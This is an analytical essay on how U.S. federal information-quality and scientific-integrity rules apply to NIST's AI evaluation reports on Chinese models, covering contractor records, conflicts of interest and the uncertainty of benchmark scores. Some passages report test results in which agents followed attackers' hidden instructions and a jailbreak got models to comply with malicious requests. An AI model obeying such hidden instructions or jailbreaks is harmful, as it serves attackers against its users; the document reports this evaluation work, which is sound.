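The argument that the finding is influential depends on what NIST could reasonably expect when it released the report. The White House had ordered such evaluations as part of its AI policy, and the Commerce Secretary used this one to warn against relying on foreign AI. The department cannot easily base that warning on the report and also maintain that it did not expect the report to affect what businesses do.

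The report was therefore probably influential under the 2002 test. The main doubt is whether the effect was substantial, because the evidence is mostly what politicians said about it.

#### Under the "principal basis" test

The same report probably was not influential under the narrower test. Lutnick did not announce a decision based on it, and Congress could have passed or rejected LaHood's bill on other grounds. It is also unclear whether members of Congress count as "federal decision-makers," since OMB wrote the memorandum for agencies.

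If the General Services Administration barred a model from federal contracts mainly because of the Center's scores, the scores would be a principal basis for a federal decision. They would not be a principal basis if the agency would have barred the model anyway because of who owned its developer.

NIST's position is defensible only if the principal-basis test is the sole test. OMB has kept the broader test in force, so NIST should have treated the DeepSeek report as influential.

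#### The 2026 reports

There is less evidence about how anyone used the Center's assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. But NIST has to classify a report before releasing it, so it always has to predict the report's effect. By July 2026 it could base that prediction on the reaction to the DeepSeek report.

Later reports may matter less than the first. A buyer who already avoids Chinese models learns little from another poor result, and some later reports are narrow, such as the Kimi K3 assessment, which covered only cyber capabilities. But a report on a popular new model may reach buyers while they are deciding whether to adopt it.

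The simplest solution would be for NIST to list comparative evaluations of widely available models as a type of influential information and have managers explain any exceptions. In M-19-15, OMB asked agencies to make such lists so that managers could classify information early enough to plan the right checks. NIST could still publish quickly, since the bulletin exempts some urgent safety information and lets the agency head defer peer review for a compelling reason.

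### Outside data and later use

A contractor's involvement does not make a finding more or less influential. The Peer Review Bulletin does not directly cover studies that outside parties give the government, but OMB applies it when an agency plans to disseminate them and the dissemination is influential. If a contractor's test is one of nineteen in a report, NIST would classify the report as a whole. The contractor's result would matter more if the main conclusion depended on it.

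A finding can also become influential after its release. In the 2002 guidelines, OMB gives the example of five studies that two agencies disseminate without expecting much effect on policy. Two years later, one of the agencies bases a major regulation on them. Before proposing the regulation, it must check whether the results can be reproduced. If they can't, the agency may still rely on the results if it meets the transparency standard and discloses any robustness checks the guidelines require.

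The same could happen to a Center score that another agency uses to justify a rule. The agency writing the rule would be responsible for the check, but it would need the Center's records, and the Center might need its contractor's. The Center therefore has good reason to secure those records even for a finding that does not seem influential at first.

### Highly influential assessments

Some influential information has to go through a stricter form of peer review. To count as a highly influential scientific assessment, a finding must meet three conditions:

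- It is influential scientific information.
- It is a scientific assessment, meaning an evaluation of a body of scientific or technical knowledge.
- It could have an impact of more than $500 million in any year, or it is novel, controversial or precedent-setting, or it has significant interagency interest.

A novel report is not highly influential just because it is novel. It has to be influential and an assessment as well.

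The DeepSeek report looks like a technology assessment, though this is debatable. OMB says assessments typically combine many inputs and use professional judgment to deal with uncertainty, and it lists technology assessments and hazard determinations as examples. The Center combined results from 19 benchmarks with information about cost, security and adoption, and drew overall conclusions about risk. The counterargument is that the Center mostly reported new measurements, whereas an assessment usually evaluates existing knowledge. That would be a good argument if the Center had reported a single benchmark score, but it is less convincing for a broad report with conclusions about national security.

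The last condition is easier to meet, because any one of its alternatives is enough. The $500 million figure is hard to apply, since nobody has published an estimate of what the report cost DeepSeek or saved its customers. OMB suggests relying on the other criteria when an agency can't easily predict the economic effect.

The report was novel. Axios described it as the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against leading American models. It may have set a precedent for the Center's later reports on Chinese developers. There was also some interagency interest, since other federal agencies had helped build the private benchmarks.

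Controversy is harder to judge. OMB is concerned with disputes about methods or interpretation, so a serious dispute about whether the Center had tested the models fairly would be enough, but a political argument about Chinese technology would not.

If the DeepSeek report was influential, it was probably highly influential too. This is less certain for later reports. A report that repeats an established method on a new model is not very novel, though it could still be highly influential if several agencies needed the result.

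### Who decides

The agency decides whether its information is influential, and at NIST the program manager makes the first judgment. Under the bulletin, the Administrator of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of OMB that oversees the quality rules, can also decide whether an assessment is highly influential. The Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review* noted that OMB had kept "significant authority" over the classification in the revised 2004 draft.

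The bulletin lets the Administrator decide that influential information is a highly influential assessment, but it does not expressly let the Administrator overrule an agency that says its information is not influential. NIST could argue that its general statement leaves the Administrator with nothing to classify. OMB would have a good reply, because it wrote the definition, oversees how agencies apply the bulletin and relies on the President's authority to supervise them. In practice, NIST would be unlikely to resist a direct instruction from the White House.

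A developer or a member of the public has much less power. They can ask NIST or OMB to reconsider a classification but can't force either to do so, because the bulletin creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Inside Climate News' *How a New White House Memo Could Undermine Science in U.S. Policy* noted that guidance like the 2019 memorandum also lacks the force of law, and that OMB did not specify what agencies should do about influential studies that don't meet it.

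### The duty to publish data and models

The Gold Standard Science order also requires agency heads, as far as practicable, to publish the data and analyses behind influential information that their agencies produce or use. The same duty covers the models that the agency used to generate the information, including their source code where relevant. There are exceptions for legal restrictions, national security, sensitive personal information and confidential business information.

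The order's definition of influence follows the broad 2002 test and includes private sector decisions. It doesn't require a finding to be the principal basis for a decision. NIST therefore can't avoid this duty just by showing that no federal decision depended on a report.

"Models" in the order means the analytical tools behind a result. In an AI evaluation, these could include the program that ran the test and the software that graded the answers. The order would not normally require the Center to publish the AI system it tested, which belongs to the developer. An AI system the Center used as a grader is a harder case, because it is part of the analysis but may belong to a private company.

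Publishing the Center's private test questions would also be a problem, because developers could overfit their models to them and the test would soon be worthless. But if the Center wrote the questions itself, they are not confidential business information, and ordinary coding questions are not a national security matter, so the Center would probably have to argue that publishing them is not practicable. It could still publish the grading code, sample questions and detailed results, and give selected researchers supervised access to the rest of the questions.

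The order's most important limit for contracted work is that it applies only to material in the agency's possession. If a contractor keeps the full test records and gives the Center only a table of scores, the Center may have little else to publish. A contract that gives the Center the answers, grading records and code would avoid this, although the contractor could still claim that some of the material is confidential.

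## Securing and checking the contractor's evidence

When the Center publishes a contractor's score in its own report, NIST has to answer for the score and can do so only with records the contractor made. The best time to secure those records is in the contract, before work starts, because a contractor that has delivered its scores and received final payment has little reason to look for old test files.

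### What "known quality" means

NIST applies its third-party rule whenever it uses outside information to develop a publication or as the basis for a decision or policy. The rule can therefore cover a contractor's unpublished result, such as one that led the Center to describe a model as risky.

The standard is known quality rather than high quality, so NIST may use a rough measurement if it knows how rough it is and tells readers. But the information must also be consistent with the rest of the guidelines, so NIST could not use a score from a broken grading program even if it disclosed the fault.

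NIST also has to disclose the information's limitations, assumptions, collection methods and uncertainties. A limitation of a chemistry test might be that it uses only written questions, which reveal little about laboratory skill. An assumption might be that a real user would give up after ten tries. The collection methods would include who wrote the questions and how the graders marked the answers. The main uncertainty would be how much the score might change if the contractor ran the test again.

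NIST's laboratory staff must keep a notebook that records their work in order and indexes their files, so that someone can find the data later. NIST relies on these notebooks to make results reproducible. The rule applies to laboratory staff, so a contractor must keep an equivalent record only if its contract requires one.

NIST also considers a body of information reliable if experience shows that it is generally accurate. This criterion helps when NIST has used a supplier's figures for years, but much less when a new test is run on a new model, and most AI evaluations are close to that.

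### What the Gold Standard Science order adds

Section 6(b) of the order has agencies hold contractors to the order's rules as if they were employees. In the Federal Register text, those rules include documenting uncertainty, being open about how likely the assumptions are, and keeping public statements consistent with the analysis. They also prohibit scientific misconduct, which includes omitting results so that the record misrepresents the research. Quietly dropping the runs in which a model failed could therefore be misconduct, but losing them through an honest software error would not be.

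The rules apply to a contractor only if the agency passes them on. Section 6(b) does not mention grant recipients or CRADA partners, so they need their own terms.

The White House science office issued guidance on the order in June 2025. The guidance applies the nine criteria to research inside and outside the agency, from project selection to closeout. Agencies should encourage researchers to deposit raw data and code in public repositories where appropriate. They must also require researchers, reviewers and the officials who fund the work to disclose conflicts of interest. Both the testers and the official who manages their contract would therefore have to disclose any conflicts.

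In the Department of Commerce's first response, the *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025), NIST said it was "evaluating the ability" to update its award criteria and reporting requirements. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), another Commerce agency, went further and planned to put the criteria into its solicitations and standard award terms. NIST proposed to measure the share of its solicitations that discuss the criteria, but a solicitation can discuss them without giving the agency any right to see a contractor's data.

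The plan also contains less about conflicts than some readers have inferred. SPARC, a group that promotes open research, writes in its *GSS Policy Brief* (2025) that Commerce has deployed "AI-driven disclosure management systems." The plan mentions those systems as an example from the patent office, so they are not evidence that NIST has such a system.

The Department of Commerce adopted firmer rules a year later. Its order *Scientific Integrity* (2026), which took effect on August 19, covers contractors, grantees, partners, associates and others who work under an agreement with the department. It should therefore cover CRADA partners and most people on loan from other organizations, whom the executive order may not cover. The department's *Updates* (2026) lists a separate new order on Gold Standard Science with the same date.

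The integrity order is weaker on enforcement. Where the department's own procedure applies, its scientific integrity officer has 14 days to assess an allegation. If the accused person works for a contractor, the integrity officer tells the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government and then tells the contractor. The contractor has "primary responsibility" for investigating itself. It must send the contracting officer a copy of its response, and the department can end the contract or partnership if the response is bad enough.

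The same order requires the department to correct scientific information that is wrong because of an honest error, and to tell the people likely to have used it. But it does not require the contractor to supply the records needed for a correction, so NIST has to get the contractor to agree to that separately.

### Getting the raw outputs and the test settings

NIST has bought outside AI testing work on a modest scale. Its *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) announced basic ordering agreements with Battelle, Deloitte, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. These agreements set general terms for orders that NIST may place later. They have a ceiling of $3 million and ran for one year from August 2025, with options for four more years. NIST had committed about $332,000 to SecureBio, according to Federal Compass' *AI Assessing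 Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*.

In September 2025 NIST also ordered tasks for testing models' cybersecurity skills from Analygence, a small business, for up to $2.1 million. HigherGov (2025) lists this as a labor-hours order, under which NIST pays for time worked. Such a contract needs a particularly clear list of what the contractor must hand over, because the contractor can be paid without producing a usable record.

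In a March notice to possible suppliers, NIST (2025) sought benchmarks, scoring methods and test tasks for software and AI research skills. It also wanted data on human performance, such as how long an expert takes to do each task. The notice describes buying a test but not the evidence needed to check its results, since it does not mention test logs, data rights or conflicts of interest. It was only market research, however, and a later contract could have covered all three.

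The evidence NIST needs from a contractor depends on what the contractor does. If the contractor writes the questions and the Center runs the test, the Center already has the models' answers but needs to know how the contractor wrote and checked the questions. If the contractor also runs the test, the Center needs nearly all the evidence from the contractor.

| What the contractor delivers | What the Center can check |
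|---|---|
| The exact model version, the test dates and how the contractor got access | That the score belongs to the model named in the report |
| Instructions, tools, time limits and number of tries | That each model took the test on comparable terms |
| Every answer, including those from failed and discarded runs | That the score follows from the answers |
| Grading rules, grading code and the individual grades | Whether graders rejected good answers or accepted bad ones |
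| The origin of each question and the experts' comments on it | Whether the test measures the skill it is supposed to measure |
| Records of how people did on the same tasks | Whether the human comparison is fair |

Suppose a contractor reports that a model completed 124 of 200 tasks, or 62%. The developer complains that 15 of the failures happened because a tool in the test setup had crashed. With the logs, the Center can check those 15 attempts. If the developer is right, the Center can rerun them or leave them out. Leaving them out would raise the score to 67%. Without the logs, the Center can't check the complaint. Rerunning the whole test may not settle the matter either, because the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model by then.

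Logs are sometimes missing for good reasons. When NIST looked for companies to host open-weight models for it in early 2026, it specified that they should not retain inference data (the questions sent to a model and its answers), Hansen reported for MeriTalk. This protects private test questions from leaking through the host, but it also means that the Center or its testing contractor has to save the records during the test.

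The simplest protection is to make the contractor deliver the logs with the scores and to have the Center open the logs before it accepts the work. A promise to provide the logs "on request" protects the Center less, because it may not discover that files are missing or unreadable until somebody challenges the result.

### The right to use what the contractor delivers

NIST may hold files that it cannot publish or show to a reviewer. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for government purchases, has a general data-rights clause long numbered 52.227-14. The clause gives the government unlimited rights to use, copy and release data that the contractor first produces under the contract. The contractor can usually hold back confidential material that it developed at its own expense. A companion clause, 52.227-16, lets the agency order data that the contract did not list,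 generally for up to three years after the agency accepts the work.

Not every contract includes these clauses. In the solicitation notice for the chemical and biological agreements, which has the same title as the award notice, NIST described the work as a commercial service bought under simplified procedures. Commercial purchases start from a standard set of terms, and the contracting officer typically has to add a data-rights clause if the agency wants one. The government also began replacing the text of the FAR part by part in 2025, so older guides may have the wrong clause numbers or wording. Anyone checking NIST's rights should read the clauses in the signed agreement and its amendments.

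Proprietary test questions cause the most trouble. A biosecurity firm may have spent years building a bank of questions that it also uses for other customers. The government would not get unlimited rights to that bank just by paying the firm to run it on one more model. Both the firm and the Center have a legitimate interest in keeping the questions private.

The contract could let the firm keep ownership of the questions while giving the Center the grades, the settings and as many of the answers as it can hold without exposing the test. The Center would also need the right to inspect the questions under supervision and to let a reviewer do the same. If the firm refuses even supervised inspection, the Center cannot really know how good the test is. It should then choose another test, or at least leave the result out of its main conclusions.

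NIST is trying, with its nonprofit research partner OpenMined, to meet the requirements of developers and data owners while keeping the scientific rigor that evaluators need (NIST, 2026). The two work under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Their work may eventually make private questions easier to check, but it does not replace a right of inspection in the contract.

Ownership can also cause problems after the test. Under the general data clause, a contractor is normally free to use and publish the data it produces. If the Center pays for new questions and does not restrict their use, the contractor could sell them to a developer whose next model the Center plans to test. A confidentiality term would prevent this, but the contractor may charge more because it could not sell the questions again.

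### When the tester also works for the developer

Conflicts of interest can arise in this field. For example, Deloitte holds one of NIST's five chemical and biological agreements and has also done evaluation work for Anthropic, whose systems the Center tests, as described in Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarizes one piece of that work, a trial in which Anthropic tested whether its model Claude helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to write a plan. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

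The two companies also have larger business ties. In October 2025 they announced an expanded alliance (Anthropic, *Deloitte will make Claude available to 470,000 people across its global network*). The deployment was Anthropic's largest to a business customer at the time. Deloitte has since launched a software security platform that runs on Claude (Deloitte, 2026).

Suppose the Center ordered a similar trial of a new Claude model and asked Deloitte to grade it. Each group has eight people, and the rubric gives each plan a score out of 100. The group without Claude averages 40 and the group with Claude averages 55, a difference of 15 points. If a grader marks two of the Claude group's plans 20 points too low, that group's average falls to 50 and a third of the measured effect disappears, making Claude look safer than it is. Even an honest grader could do this, because judging a complicated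 plan leaves plenty of room for opinion.

In federal contracting, this kind of conflict is called "impaired objectivity," meaning that a contractor's other business could affect the judgment the government is paying for. The contracting officer can avoid the conflict by choosing another contractor or reduce it through safeguards.

Choosing someone else is hard. Anthropic's evaluation of its Mythos Preview model used long virology tasks that Deloitte, SecureBio and Signature Science had jointly developed, according to notes titled *SecureBio*. All three have agreements with NIST. Signature Science (2025) lists trials with novice scientists and simulated attacks on models among its services, and says that both AI developers and agencies have sought help from the scientific community. The notes on the virology tasks do not mention Battelle or Frontier Design Group, but they might have other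 ties. Banning everyone who has worked for a developer would exclude many of the people who know how to do these tests.

For the trial in this example, a reasonable arrangement would be to let Deloitte grade the plans under four conditions:

- Deloitte discloses its work for Anthropic, its purchases from Anthropic and its products that depend on Claude.
- The Center removes participants' names and anything that reveals which group wrote a plan before the graders see it.
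- A grader with no significant ties to Anthropic marks a sample of the same plans, and Center staff settle large disagreements.
- The graders keep the Center's test materials away from colleagues who work with Anthropic.

Deloitte should not also write the rubric alone or decide how large a difference counts as dangerous. Hiding the group labels would not correct a rubric that was too lenient.

The Center should ask the contractor to update its disclosure with every order and again before the Center publishes. NIST awarded Deloitte its agreement in August 2025, two months before the companies announced their expanded alliance. A form that Deloitte completed only at the award could have been accurate then but missing the most important tie by the time NIST placed an order. The Center should also ask about the test itself, including who paid for it, because a developer that helped fund a set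 of tasks may know them well enough for its models to do unusually well on them.

### Approval of publication and help with corrections

The Center always controls what goes into its own report, so it needs a publication clause only for what the contractor releases independently, such as a paper, a blog post or a page advertising its work for the government.

A right of approval gives the Center the most control. The Center can stop a contractor from publishing dangerous details, announcing a score early or making a claim that the data do not support. But this right also makes the release agency-sponsored, so the quality rules would probably cover it. The Center would then have to check the contractor's publication as carefully as its own and handle requests to correct it.

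A purchasing clause can have this effect without mentioning the quality rules. The FAR's "special works" clause, long numbered 52.227-17, generally prevents a contractor from releasing data it produced under the contract without the contracting officer's written permission. An agency might choose the clause just to own the material outright, but it would also gain a power much like approval.

The other option is to require notice. The contractor sends the Center a draft 30 days before release, considers the Center's comments and removes classified or confidential details, but makes the final decision. The contractor remains responsible for its own publication, but the Center cannot stop it from exaggerating.

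For tests involving weapons or serious cyberattacks, approval is worth the extra work because a careless release could do real harm and the Center could not take it back. For an ordinary coding benchmark, notice is probably enough. The Center should choose between them deliberately, since it might otherwise end up with whichever one a standard clause specifies.

Whichever option it chooses, the Center will need the contractor's help if someone finds an error. NIST tries to answer a correction request within 60 days and needs the requester's agreement to take more than 120. But it sets no deadline for making a request, and the cybersecurity order was due to end on August 31, 2026, after a year. A request could easily arrive after the contractor's team had moved to other projects.

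The contract should therefore state how long the contractor must keep its records and how quickly it must answer questions, including after the final payment. It should require the contractor to report any error it discovers. It should also settle who pays for new work. The contractor could reasonably pay to correct its own mistakes, while the Center pays if it wants to repeat a sound test only to answer a complaint.

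### Who checks the work inside NIST

NIST still has to read the work its contractors deliver. For economic impact studies, the employees who oversee the contract do this, rather than the Editorial Review Board, which has members from each major technical division. If another agency pays for an economic study, it can also require outside peer review.

NIST's guidelines name no separate review practice for contractors' AI tests. How the work is reviewed depends mainly on the form of publication. Manuscripts for NIST's technical series go to the Editorial Review Board, and these would include any containing a contractor's results. For reports that the Center posts on its website, the guidelines list acceptable methods, such as review by supervisors or colleagues, checklists and management controls. NIST can use any combination that suits the importance of the information. Under these rules,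 a contractor's score could be published after only the contract's managers had checked it.

Involving the managers is useful because they know what NIST ordered, what went wrong during the work and which promises the contractor has not kept. An outsider might miss that the contractor tested an older version of the model than the one in the order.

But they are poorly placed to be the only reviewers. They may have written the specification, helped choose the contractor and approved its payments, so if the test is unsound, part of the mistake may be theirs. They may also be under pressure to publish on time. Under the rule for economic studies, outside work gets less independent review than staff work, although NIST usually knows less about how an outsider produced its figures.

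A flawed Deloitte report in Australia shows that a client can't rely on a large firm's own checks. A government department there paid AU$439,000 for a 237-page report that contained fake citations, misquoted legal rulings and references to academic work that did not exist, according to The National CIO Review's *Deloitte Accelerates Claude Expansion Amid Government Refund Controversy*. A revised version disclosed that an OpenAI model had been used to help draft the report. The report wasn't about AI testing, but a contractor's description of its methods could contain the same kind of error. Looking up a sample of the references would have had a good chance of revealing the problem. NIST should also require contractors to disclose where they used AI, especially for grading.

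A better review of an AI evaluation would divide the job between two people. The contract manager would confirm that the contractor delivered what NIST ordered. A NIST scientist who had no part in the contract would then recalculate the score from the stored answers, read a sample of the transcripts and regrade some of them without seeing the contractor's grades. That scientist should be able to delay publication if the records do not support the result. These checks would take perhaps a few days for a simple benchmark and much longer for a trial with human participants, so the Center would have to schedule time for them before placing the order.

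## Checking the numbers and stating their uncertainty

Recalculating a score from the stored answers can confirm the arithmetic, but not that the model would score about the same on another day or on other questions. NIST's guidelines address both problems by calling for results that others can reproduce and, for most measurements, a numerical statement of uncertainty.

### Two meanings of "reproducible"

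The quality rules use OMB's definition of reproducibility, under which a result must be "capable of being substantially reproduced" from the original data with identical methods. A repeated analysis only has to give a similar result, but NIST tolerates less imprecision in information with more important effects. Its rule on laboratory notebooks supports reproducibility, because nobody can repeat an analysis without the data and a record of the methods.

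For metrology, the science of measurement, NIST uses a different definition of reproducibility, taken from the International Vocabulary of Metrology. Under that definition, reproducibility is how closely measurements agree when conditions such as the laboratory, the operator or the instrument change.

An AI score can easily be reproducible in OMB's sense but not in the metrological one. Suppose the Center's records show that a model solved 74% of a set of software tasks, and a reviewer gets 74% from the same records. Another laboratory then runs the model with different agent software (the program that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and gets 80%, though neither the Center nor the laboratory has made a mistake. CAISI (2026) acknowledged this problem in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. CAISI noted that its own scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public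 software test that has since lost much of its value, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and the amount of text the model could process.

### When the test is secret or the model is gone

An evaluation with secret questions can still be reproduced in OMB's sense, because a reviewer with supervised access can recalculate the score. People without access need an indirect check, such as writing new tasks of the same kind and seeing whether the models rank in the same order. A different ranking might only reflect differences between the old and new tasks.

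A program NIST started in July 2026 may help a little. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, researchers can contribute datasets that stay hidden from model developers, and NIST will test leading models on them. Developers can also submit their models. A researcher who contributed the questions would be well placed to spot a strange result, but NIST would still both hold the data and score the models.

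Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it again, even if its developer stops offering it. A closed model is available only through its developer's service or a cloud company's, so once they retire it, its stored answers may be the only evidence left. Outsiders may also never have had access to the version that was tested. For its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI measured the abilities of some American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, and the public cannot get those versions.

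An outsider who doubts the DeepSeek V4 evaluation can therefore run V4 again, but not on the Center's private tests.

### What the margin of error should cover

NIST Policy 1800.00 requires measurement results to include quantitative statements of uncertainty, in a uniform style. The guidance is in two technical notes, from 1994 and 2015. The 1994 note, Technical Note 1297, covers both uncertainty that scientists can estimate statistically and uncertainty they have to judge by other means, such as past experience with an instrument. NIST applies the policy to "most" of its measurement results, including those from applied research. The policy does not mention AI scores, but NIST calls its AI testing measurement science, so there is no obvious reason to exempt them.

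An evaluator first has to decide which quantity an AI test's uncertainty refers to. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the much larger set of similar questions that the test is supposed to represent.

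An evaluator could measure a model's benchmark accuracy on a test of 30 mathematics problems very precisely by running the model on them hundreds of times. The model's generalized accuracy would still be quite uncertain, because 30 problems are a small sample of all the problems somebody could have written. Using data from 22 models, NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Buyers generally care about generalized accuracy, because they will ask the model questions that are not on the test.

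Neither quantity includes the effect of the test setup, which can be larger. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt supplied by the developer, and the scores were 5-10% lower without it. The errors CAISI published for those scores were between 0.8 and 1.4 points. A reader who took those errors as the whole uncertainty would think the scores were much more certain than they were.

The Center also uses the ± sign to mean different things. In the V4 evaluation it marks a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. The GLM-5.2 assessment does not label the ± figures in its table, but they match one standard error, which is about half as wide. For example, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of 285 hacking challenges, which gives a standard error of √(0.393 × 0.607 / 285), or 2.9 points, the same figure as in the table. This fault is small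 and easy to fix, but a uniform policy is meant to prevent it.

### The first DeepSeek evaluation and Kimi K2 Thinking

The Center's 2025 evaluation compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. NIST reported these main results:

- The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
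- Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely on average than American frontier models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions.
- R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, which is a trick for getting past a model's refusals. The American models complied with 8%.
- One American model, which Axios identified as GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance across 13 benchmarks.
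- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

The jailbreak gap is so large that sampling error is unlikely to explain it, although another jailbreak might have produced a different gap. The hijacking result is harder to interpret because NIST's announcement gives the ratio without the two rates. Rates of 1% and 12% give the same twelvefold ratio as rates of 5% and 60%, but a company choosing a model for its email system would want to know which pair it was. The tests also ran in a simulated environment, where hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

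In December 2025 CAISI published a shorter evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. It compared the model with six others on eight benchmarks and found that Kimi was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American ones. Kimi solved 56.2% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 66.7% for Opus 4. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when the questions were in Chinese, and with 7% when they were in English. CAISI had expanded this set of questions since the DeepSeek evaluation and warned readers not to compare the two sets of scores.

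That warning was good practice, but the Center published the table of capability scores without margins of error. This matters for its conclusion that Kimi was "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. Kimi made its largest gains in those areas, including a rise from 36.7% to 50.5% on one hacking test, though it made no gain on the other. On the 30-problem OTIS-AIME mathematics test, it scored 84.3%, against 77.6% for V3.1, a difference of two problems. Without an error estimate, a reader can't tell whether either gain was real.

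### How the DeepSeek V4 scale works

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on May 1, 2026, includes margins of error for its overall scores. The Center tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then combined results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models into one scale.

The method comes from exam research, where it is called item response theory. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

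p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of completing the task. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Because the fit takes difficulty into account, the scale can include models that did not all attempt the same tasks.

CAISI converted the abilities into points, so that each 200-point increase triples a model's odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task has odds of 1. On the same task, a model 200 points higher has odds of 3, or a 75% chance, and one 400 points higher has odds of 9, or a 90% chance.

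DeepSeek V4 scored 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 ± 46. The uncertainty of the gap has to be calculated from both margins, not judged by comparing the two ranges by eye. If the errors are independent, the combined margin is √(28² + 46²), or about 54, so the gap is 51 ± 54.

| Model and score | V4's position relative to it | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, 749 ± 46 | 51 points ahead | 3 behind to 105 ahead |
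| Opus 4.6, 999 ± 27 | 199 points behind | 160 to 238 behind |
| GPT-5.5, 1260 ± 28 | 460 points behind | 420 to 500 behind |

The true gap between V4 and GPT-5.4 mini may be zero. If the two models were equally able, a measured gap of 51 points or more in either direction would turn up about 6% of the time. Even a true gap of 51 points would raise a 50% chance of success only to about 57%. V4's gap to Opus 4.6 is clear, as is its larger gap to GPT-5.5.

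But the errors are probably not independent, because the models took many of the same tasks. If the fit makes those tasks look easier than they are, it will underrate both models, and subtracting one score from the other will cancel some of the error. A correlation of only about 0.12 between the errors would be enough for the range to exclude zero. The errors could also move in opposite directions, for example if the suite has many tasks that V4 is good at and few that GPT-5.4 mini is good at. The Center could settle this by comparing the two models task by task.

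V4 seems slightly better on the individual scores. It beat GPT-5.4 mini on six benchmarks and tied on two. GPT-5.4 mini apparently has no score on the remaining one, the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, because of technical problems with its run. CAISI called the two overall scores "similar," which is a fair description.

#### What a single number hides

The formula gives each model a single ability score for all kinds of task, and this does not fit V4 very well. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead, so it should have about three times V4's odds of success on any task. But V4 scored higher than Opus on all three mathematics tests, 97% to 92% on one, and slightly higher on FrontierScience, a test of expert scientific reasoning. Opus was far ahead on ARC-AGI-2, on hacking and on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language.

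The overall gap therefore depends on how much weight each domain gets. The Center weighted the five domains equally, which is reasonable but not the only option, and the ± figures do not appear to account for other weightings. The July assessment of GLM-5.2 has no abstract reasoning domain, and its scale uses 15 benchmarks rather than 16. Someone comparing the May and July scales could mistake a change in the tests for a change in the models.

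### Eight months behind, or four

CAISI's main finding was that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results put V4 close to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI did not give a margin of error for the eight-month estimate.

If the American frontier rose from about 800 points to GPT-5.5's 1260 in eight months, it gained nearly 60 points a month. At that rough rate, V4's margin of 28 points would change the lag by only about half a month.

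The choice of benchmarks can change the estimated lag by much more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that on its own index the best open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks with published data and code, put the lag at 8-10 months on private benchmarks and 4-6 months on public ones. These estimates compare open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but the leading open models in 2026 were mostly Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap a good deal.

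The difference may arise because developers train their models, deliberately or not, on public test questions. If so, the private tests are the better guide and the Center is right to use them. The private tests may instead be harder or test other skills, or both explanations could be true. The hacking benchmark in the V4 evaluation gives some support to the second explanation, because the Center later described that benchmark as public and V4 still did poorly on it.

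### Was V4 cheaper?

CAISI also reported that V4 was more cost efficient than "other models of similar capability." It compared V4 with one model, GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that passed its filters for performance and price. V4 was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, and across all seven its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more.

Suppose there was no difference in cost, and each benchmark was a coin toss. Of the 128 possible sequences of seven tosses, 21 have five heads, 7 have six and 1 has seven, so at least five heads would come up 29 times in 128, or 23% of the time. Five out of seven is therefore weak evidence that V4 is generally cheaper. It may be even weaker, since three of the seven benchmarks are mathematics contests and are likely to give similar results.

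The count does not measure the size of the savings, so it does not show that the costs were equal. A better analysis would use each task's cost to estimate the average saving, with a margin of error. The Center calculated costs only for tasks that both models solved, which is fair for comparing successes but leaves out the money spent on failures.

The result also depends heavily on how often the models reuse text they have already processed. V4's price for new input was $1.74 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), more than twice GPT-5.4 mini's $0.75, but its price for reused input was about a fifth of GPT-5.4 mini's. A buyer whose work involves little reuse might find V4 more expensive. The figures support the narrower statement that, at the listed prices, V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on most of the benchmarks compared.

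### What outsiders can and cannot check

The V4 evaluation is fairly open about its methods. The Center disclosed the formula, weighting, token budgets and developer-recommended settings it used, and explained why it left two benchmarks out of the cost comparison. Three other disclosures are especially useful, though each has a limit.

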